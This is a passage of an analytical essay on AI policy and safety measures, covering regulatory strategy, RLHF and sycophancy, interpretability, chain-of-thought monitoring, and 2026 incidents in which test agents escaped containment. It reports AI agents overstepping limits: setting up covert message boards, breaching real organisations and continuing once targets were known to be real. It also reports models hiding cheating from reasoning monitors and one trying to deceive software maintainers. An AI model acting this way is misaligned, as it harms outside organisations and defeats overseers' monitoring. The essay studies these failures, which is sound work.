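3. A technology that powerful, with major military uses, will eventually need government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for oversight takes years.

Their proposals include reports from companies to government, published safety policies, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security at AI companies and much better pay for experts in public service. They estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training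 run for the base model behind a leading system.

People with very different views of AI can accept the second premise. The third is harder for a libertarian to accept. Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone thinks people should be free to buy nuclear weapons, but the comparison works only if AI has military uses on that scale, which the second premise leaves open. The fourth premise supports the strategy but also limits it, because if capacity takes five years to build and transformative AI arrives in two, the preparations come too late. Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled, and might not be enough if the danger were imminent.

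Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on such measures. They write that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the money many times over. This argument leaves out the chance of harm, which halved the expected benefit of one of Open Philanthropy's hypothetical grants. An equal chance of equally large harm would cancel the benefit, however important the transition. Winter and Bullock do warn governments about counterproductive measures, but their case for almost unlimited spending applies only once someone has shown that a measure is more likely to help than to harm.

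Avoiding heavy rules is itself a contested policy. In a later article, Bullock (2026) claims that radical optionality is better than the status quo "under most worldviews". Someone who wants AI companies to be licensed could agree and still prefer a licensing law. Winter and Bullock answer that this person should support their measures anyway while campaigning for more. That is good advice if the measures make a stricter law easier to pass, but not if legislators treat them as a substitute for one.

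The comparison can change quickly, as opinion at Anthropic shows. In May 2026, co-founder Jack Clark presented radical optionality in *Import AI 456* as a third way between regulating and not regulating. A month later, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policies which preserve optionality, such as transparency laws, "are not enough". Anthropic now proposed giving governments the authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

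### If a bad government inherits the powers

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a government might use its new capacity to punish opponents or entrench itself, so they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. Their example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in which, in their view, the government appeared to be misusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that in a real emergency one might want the government to be able to do the same things, such as shutting a company out of military supply chains or forcing it to change a model.

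A power held in reserve can therefore do harm if a later government abuses it. Let p be the chance that a government that would abuse the power inherits it, B the benefit if a good government has it, and H the harm if a bad one does. The power is worth creating if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means p must be less than B/(B + H). With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 30, p must be below 25 per cent. If the harm is 2, the limit rises to about 83 per cent.

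H should include only the harm that the bad government could not have done without the inherited power. A government with a loyal legislature can pass its own laws, so an inherited power mainly saves it time and a public debate. This makes some of the proposed measures fairly safe, such as a law that stops companies from firing whistleblowers, which gives an abusive government little it could use. Flexible definitions are riskier, because an agency that can decide which companies a rule covers can also use the rule against a company it dislikes. Reports on how companies protect their models would be useful to a government that wanted to seize a model.

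Abuse may also be most likely when the power matters most. If AI becomes as important as Winter and Bullock think possible, controlling it will be worth far more to an ambitious leader than it is today.

Their main safeguard is oversight by elected officials, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. White House oversight doesn't protect against abuse by the White House, and in the Anthropic dispute they accused the executive branch. A reader of Bullock's article cited the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling that the Federal Trade Commission is not independent of the president, and doubted that such an agency could build up an expert staff. Giving each power an expiry date would limit the danger, but a power could expire shortly before a government needed it. Winter and Bullock suggest a law barring officials from using AI systems that agree to carry out illegal orders,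 which would help only if the government obeyed it.

### One reporting rule under four tests

The abandoned American rule would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to a federal office their safety test results and how they protected the models from theft. All the writers who compared worldviews, along with Winter and Bullock, favour some form of reporting or disclosure, so this rule is a good candidate for a policy that works on every view.

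With three scenarios, three worldviews, three sets of values and three levels of execution, a full test would have to cover 81 combinations. An analyst who starts with the most favourable combination and changes one factor at a time examines only nine of them. Even a test of all 81 would leave out considerations that nobody has thought of.

The rule does fairly well across scenarios. If progress stalls, companies and officials have wasted a small amount of work, so the rule is a low-regret action. If progress is very fast, the information could be extremely valuable, but an email every few months might arrive after the company has built the next model. The rule would also have to cover models used only inside a company, or it would miss the secret progress that worried both camps in the joint statement.

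People with different worldviews agree on the idea of reporting but agree less on what should be reported. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers pay too much attention to dangerous capabilities and too little to how criminals and others really use AI. *AI 2027* raises concerns that require knowing how close companies are to automating their own research. An office with twenty staff can't investigate both equally. Both sides want the information made public quickly, whereas Winter and Bullock would keep the sensitive parts inside government.

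Support for this reporting rule depends less on a person's values than support for a licence does, because a company that reports its results can still build what it likes. Someone who cares most about preventing extinction will readily accept the small burden, but someone more concerned with limiting state power will ask what else officials might do with the reports, and could reasonably oppose the rule if an abusive government seemed likely.

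Poor execution does the most damage. The table gives invented payoffs for the rule, compared with having no rule.

| | Progress stalls | Steady progress | Very fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff read the reports and act on them | −1 | +5 | +20 |
| Nobody reads them, but people assume that someone does | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Thieves obtain them | −2 | −5 | −20 |

If the chances of the three rows are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the rule's average value is +8.5 when progress is very fast and +1.9 when it is steady. If the chances are 25, 60 and 15 per cent, the averages fall to −1 and −0.7, and the rule does more harm than good on average in all three scenarios. Debating how fast AI will advance would not reveal that the rule's value depends on these chances.

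The government would be more likely to read the reports and keep them safe if it hired the staff and secured the office before the first one arrived. It could also publish more of what companies tell it, so that outsiders would read the reports even if officials didn't, but thieves and rivals would learn more too. Winter and Bullock propose publishing the harmless parts and keeping the rest confidential. The confidential part would include the details of how companies guard their models, which would be the most useful to a thief, and a government office that may be short of staff would have to review and protect them.

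## Technical safety work once thought safe to support, 2015 to 2026

Luke Muehlhauser found it harder to tell whether an action would help or harm in AI policy than in technical safety research. A research method can't give a bad government new powers, so technical work looked safer to fund. But critics later attacked several kinds of research that people worried about AI had promoted.

Critics claimed that the work failed to deliver what it promised, that it made AI more capable or more profitable, and that it did more harm than good overall. The last claim needs much more evidence than the other two. Suppose a method lowers the chance of a catastrophe by B, brings dangerous AI forward by d days, and each lost day of preparation raises that chance by h. The method does net harm only if d × h is greater than B. If B is 0.1 percentage points, d is 10 and h is 0.005 points, the method still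 lowers the risk by 0.05 points overall. If B is zero, the method has failed, but it does harm only if it also speeds up AI. B can also be negative if people trust a method that doesn't work and drop other precautions.

### Openness in research

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of its two co-chairs, defended this approach on safety grounds, arguing that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest.

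Other people who worried about AI were less sure. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that the AI safety community disagreed about openness, although many people had good reason to fear a concentration of power. In a January 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued it, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. OpenAI's post omits the end of that sentence, but VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes it. There, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

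In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom explains that sharing helps with recruitment because able young researchers want to publish to build their reputations. He is mainly concerned with the long term, and his conclusions about openness depend on what a developer shares.

He is most worried about sharing code and scientific results. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its system is finished. With a lead of a year it can stop and do the work, but with a lead of two months it would have to let a rival overtake it. In a close race, the leader also risks being overtaken if it uses a safety method that slows its system down.

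But openness also makes it less likely that one group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders check a developer's safety work. Bostrom thinks outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of feedback about a system's capability but much less about its safety. Whether openness is good on balance also depends on values. Almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want powerful AI soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about the risk of extinction.

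A developer could share everything early, when the information will spread anyway, and stop later. But Bostrom pointed out that if the developer can reverse the policy, the policy does not guarantee that the developer will share the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons for openness. He was more confident about sharing methods for controlling AI, writing that this "seems unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else.

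OpenAI did become less open. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing and make sharing safety research more important. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. In a March 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Sutskever said of open-sourcing, "Flat out, we were wrong", because AGI would be too powerful to give away. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, but it now emphasises access to its products over access to its research. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says he wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. He calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to release systems in steps and learn from how people use them.

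Openness clearly helped advance AI capabilities. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. It is much harder to show that openness did net harm, because nobody knows how fast or how close the race would have been if companies had kept such results secret. OpenAI's retreat from openness is weak evidence that openness was dangerous, since by then the company also needed billions of dollars a year and had products to protect.

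### Training from human feedback

In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the safety methods that researchers shared openly. OpenAI presented it as a step towards safe AI because people could compare examples of what the system did and say which they preferred, instead of writing a goal in code, where a small mistake could lead to dangerous behaviour.

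For a language model, the method has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If people choose A in 60 per cent of comparisons, the scores that fit best differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

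The developers then train the main model to write answers that score highly. To stop it drifting too far from the original model, they maximise the average of r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where r(y) is the score of answer y, π₀(y) and π(y) are the chances that the original and the new model give that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The best possible model gives each answer its original chance multiplied by e^(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the chances add up to one.

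This second stage is designed to give people more of what they choose, so it can magnify a small bias in their choices. Suppose the people comparing answers prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 60 per cent of the time, and the original model gives the two equally often. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the new model flatters the user 88 per cent of the time.

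Critics were more concerned that RLHF had made commercial chatbots possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led some of the early research at OpenAI, defended the work. He thought researchers could not make much progress on harder problems until they had built the simple version and seen how it failed. He also argued that more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems help people judge answers too difficult to judge alone, would need the same machinery, and that companies would have adopted something similar before long. He did not claim that all work on RLHF makes AI safer, and said researchers should be able to name the failure they are trying to fix.

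Readers who replied to him disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. One said RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3 model, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. The counterargument was that people liked ChatGPT because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well. The best available comparison was between two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other trained with a reward model. Some readers saw only a modest difference between them, and OpenAI may also have used different data for each.

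The dispute narrowed once both sides used numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. A defender guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. If RLHF was responsible for half of that, d in the earlier formula is between about 4 and 14 days. The critic thought the extra money would speed up AGI more than most investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

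Another reader pointed out that if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, its inventors did little good as well as little harm. The reply was that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters, which is true of the benefits as well as the harms.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The tendency to flatter users became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday.

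OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how the thumbs signal can be useful at a low weight but harmful at a higher one. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points.

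Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, so each would have passed a no-regret test. Testing them separately would not have revealed their combined effect.

The automated tests had also looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and trusted the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release even when the measurements look good. Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered flattery an industry-wide problem, and that fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

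RLHF made models much better at following instructions but did not make them reliably honest. Training on human preferences is still a common part of building a chatbot in 2026. RLHF also made models more useful and easier to sell, though the size of that effect is disputed. The evidence does not show whether RLHF did more harm than good, because the estimates of lost time are guesses and nobody has measured how much the method reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

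Bostrom's advice on openness is also hard to apply to RLHF. He favoured sharing safety methods unless they would reveal too much else, but RLHF also made the product better, so nobody could have shared the safety method without sharing the product improvement.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

A model may become more truthful after training because of a safety technique or simply because it has become more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues examined how often safety tests fail to distinguish these two causes. They gave each of many language models a capability score, which was a weighted sum of its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety test.

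Rank correlation, the measure they used, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives invented ranks for five models.

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
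| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A developer could move up the truthfulness ranking just by building a larger model. Results on the jailbreak test, which measures how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, depend much more on factors other than size.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with models' capability, including scores on a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The correlation was generally much weaker for tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

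A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A more capable model that gives fewer wrong medical answers is safer for patients. But companies will pay for that improvement anyway, so a donor who funds it adds little. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test measures anything important.

The study led to better tests in at least one area. In 2025 Ren and other researchers published MASK, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first asks a model a neutral question, then pressures it to say something else, for example by having it write publicity for a company. A model is inaccurate if its neutral answer is wrong, and dishonest if it contradicts that answer under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. An older test of truthfulness could have made them look more honest as well.

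### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Muehlhauser's 2023 list included funding for this work, which seemed natural to support because engineers can usually make a machine safer once they understand how it works. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had listed ways the work might reduce the risk from AI, such as predicting what future systems will do and checking whether a model is deceiving people.

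A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, which calculates p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) from a list of activations x. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples, such as harmless and harmful requests, so that p is high for the harmful ones.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to convert x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then approximate x as Df, where D is a table of learned numbers. Training minimises ‖x − Df‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person can recognise, possibly one that nobody thought to look for.

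*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) goes through Nanda's list and rejects nearly all of it. It argues that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour they already knew about, that interpretability had shown little ability to predict anything, and that other methods could pursue each of its aims more directly. The post also warns that successful interpretability could help developers build more capable systems.

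Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed, replying that this was the wrong way to reason about new science because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a good reason to fund some basic research, but it could justify almost any research programme, so a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend on this one.

In March 2025 Nanda's team published results that supported part of the criticism. The team had tried to use sparse autoencoders to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples, but simple linear probes did better and needed less computation. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year argued that the field should choose projects by whether they help with a measurable safety problem.

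The test was hard for sparse autoencoders because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An experiment at Anthropic the same month was closer to the original hope. The company trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of a sparse autoencoder. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment does not show how much interpretability contributed.

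Interpretability is also used to test commercial models. When testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This evidence is useful because Apollo Research found that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as progress. In a forum discussion, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, critics of Google DeepMind's new approach argue that interpretability takes more resources than methods that look only at a model's outputs, and that judging both by the same results favours improving scores over understanding models. They are also sceptical of newer tools that describe a model's activations in words, because a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the tool may describe thoughts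 the model did not have.

The criticism that interpretability did not work is right about one use of sparse autoencoders but too broad for the whole field. Some evidence suggests that interpretability research helped capabilities. Anthropic's researchers had identified parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and designers of an alternative to the transformer used the same kind of pattern to test their design. But the alternative did not replace the transformer, and nothing so far shows net harm. The larger downside may have been that interpretability kept researchers from doing other safety work.

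### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model is about to cheat on a programming task, a person or another AI system may be able to read the plan there in plain English. This is much easier than interpreting activations, and it took developers little extra work because they had already trained models to reason in order to make them more capable.

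In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper calling the monitoring of models' written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They argued that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word, so it often has to write down intermediate steps to solve a hard problem. A dangerous plan with many steps is therefore likely to leave a written trace. They recommended that developers keep measuring how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning, and consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.

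"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning might not last. Developers might train models to write shorter or less readable reasoning, or build systems that reason without words. They might also punish a model for writing down bad intentions. OpenAI had tried this in an experiment earlier that year, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

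Even untouched reasoning can be incomplete. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic slipped hints about the right answer into questions and checked how often the models' reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them about 25 per cent of the time, and the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that such hints are a poor test, because a model can use one without writing out any steps. When they gave models harmful tasks that were too hard to do without written steps, the models struggled to hide their actions from a monitor. Reading the reasoning is therefore more useful for catching a complicated plan than a simple bias. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had become harder to monitor.

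Reading a model's chain of reasoning has caught misbehaviour that a check of the final answer would have missed. It did little to advance capabilities, because companies wanted reasoning models anyway. But it could do net harm if a developer treats reasoning that shows no misbehaviour as proof of safety and gives up other checks. Keeping the reasoning readable may also require a company to reject a training method that would make its model faster or more capable. Bostrom warned in 2017 that a developer in a close race might be unable to make such a sacrifice.

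## Governance measures once thought safe to support, 2023 to 2026

Schuett and colleagues report that experts in GovAI's 2023 survey gave dangerous capability evaluations an average score of 1.88 out of 2 and outside audits of models 1.80. Governments were starting to regulate models by the computing power used to train them, and the United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. All four measures have since had some use. Testing caused the most visible trouble when some AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026.

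### The testing incidents of 2026

In a typical cybersecurity test, an agent tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Testers often switch off the safeguards used in commercial products to learn what the model could do for a criminal who had bypassed them. The test is safe only if the agent can't attack anything real.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the largest incident to 12 May, when an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Agents that were supposed to work alone began using the store as a message board and also found ways onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When the store failed in early July, the people who repaired it did not know how significant the messages were. Their repair erased the board, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

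By 8 July the agents had built a new board. Over the next few days, while looking for answers to the test, they entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found the agents only after an alert on 19 July. By then they also controlled one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

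OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The tests took place in environments built by Irregular, an Israeli security-testing firm. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open.

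- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
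- An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

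Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that carried out 10,000 runs would have a 35 per cent chance of at least one such incident, and one that carried out 100,000 would have a 99 per cent chance. These estimates assume that runs are independent, but four of the six were repeats of one exercise, so incidents would tend to cluster.

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. The Record reports that OpenAI and Meta had both disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests, and ComplexDiscovery dates OpenAI's disclosure to 4 August. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total.

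Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a public software project into accepting harmful code. A maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

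### What the testers changed

Anthropic had resumed outside cyber evaluations by 31 August, under new rules it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each tester wrote its own list of changes, but the lists are very similar.

| | Keeping the agent in | Watching the test | Instructions and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access | Monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and stopping |
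| Anthropic | No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | Software that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person | Prompts that state what is off limits, and a check that the task has a solution |
| AISI | Internet access only where staff can justify it | Monitoring that can flag or block an action during the test | A check that the intended solution works |

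OpenAI also now tells staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule might have helped in May, when the team that saw the message board did not get word of the problem to the people who could have stopped it.

### Testing or its execution

Most of these changes are ordinary precautions, which suggests that poor execution was the main problem. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. When it repeated the test with the instructions and controls of the commercial ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. AISI already used finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to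 find four models* calls Anthropic's four incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures.

Anthropic took a similar view in July, thinking that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had changed its mind. In its later assessment, Anthropic reports that its staff replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and had been reckless. Its own checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

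The tests produced important information, and AISI argues that it exists to find this kind of behaviour. But the tests exposed people to risk who had not agreed to take part, and AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. A well-contained test could have revealed much of the same behaviour at far less risk to outsiders.

But some of the danger comes from the purpose of the tests. To find the limits of a capable model, testers need tasks that it can barely do, and such tasks encourage it to look for other ways to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Irregular adds that a test without internet access can be unrealistic, since real attackers use the internet. As models improve, testers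 will have to choose more often between a realistic test and a safe one.

If companies stopped testing, they would know less about which safeguards a new model needs. Testing offered less of this benefit in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. But the agents' unauthorised messages began in training, so a ban on tests would not have removed the problem.

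AISI gives the best explanation of how a widely supported measure became risky. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. GovAI's respondents in 2023 were rating tests of much weaker systems. A better candidate for a no-regret measure in 2026 is testing combined with containment and live monitoring, though this combination may still fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but that a separate monitor that reviewed models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led that monitor to treat everything as simulated.

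### Outside audits

Critics worry that outside audits reassure people without finding the worst problems. To use invented numbers, suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and the company's precautions stop 80 per cent of such faults from hurting anyone. The chance of harm is then 2 per cent. If an auditor finds 60 per cent of the faults and the company fixes them, the chance of a remaining fault falls to 4 per cent and the chance of harm to 0.8 per cent. But if the company relaxes after passing the audit, so that its precautions stop only 40 per cent of faults, the chance of harm rises to 2.4 per cent. The audit increases the chance of harm if the precautions become less than 50 per cent effective.

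A poor audit can therefore still be useful if nobody relies on it too much. Its usefulness depends partly on what the auditor can see and publish, and companies have controlled both. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many important events happened that week, but the first message and the missed warnings came in May and June.

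METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

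METR later gained more freedom. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR staff received office space and company computers but could not access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers still need permission to publish.

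Some security specialists doubted that this was enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to find real problems where it had time to look but leave the rest unexamined. Still, he said he would rather have the arrangement than not.

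Two METR reports from 5 November show both the value of such reviews and their limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. The decision to publish the second finding suggests that METR was not just trying to please the company.

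The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. They could publish their main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the details would help other developers go faster and so increase the risk. He may be right, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

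Anyone who relies on outside audits also has to trust a very small group of auditors. Anthropic has hired METR to investigate its four incidents, and AISI intended to use METR for its own. If METR overlooks a kind of danger, several reviews could miss it. More auditors would help only if they had different methods and enough access to use them.

Governments now rely partly on outside evaluators. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent evaluations of the most powerful models, with exceptions. A California law from the same year requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, American companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These measures give auditors more influence but make false assurance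 more harmful, since more officials may rely on it. Companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it examines, which removes one conflict of interest, but a developer could still favour a lenient evaluator.

### Thresholds of training compute

Several proposals from 2023 applied only to very large models. Lawmakers defined these by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a threshold based on it excludes nearly all universities and small companies. It was also a reasonable guide to capability, because models had generally improved as developers used more compute to train them.

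Training a typical language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it learns from. A model with one trillion adjustable values and 17 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at that level. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise.

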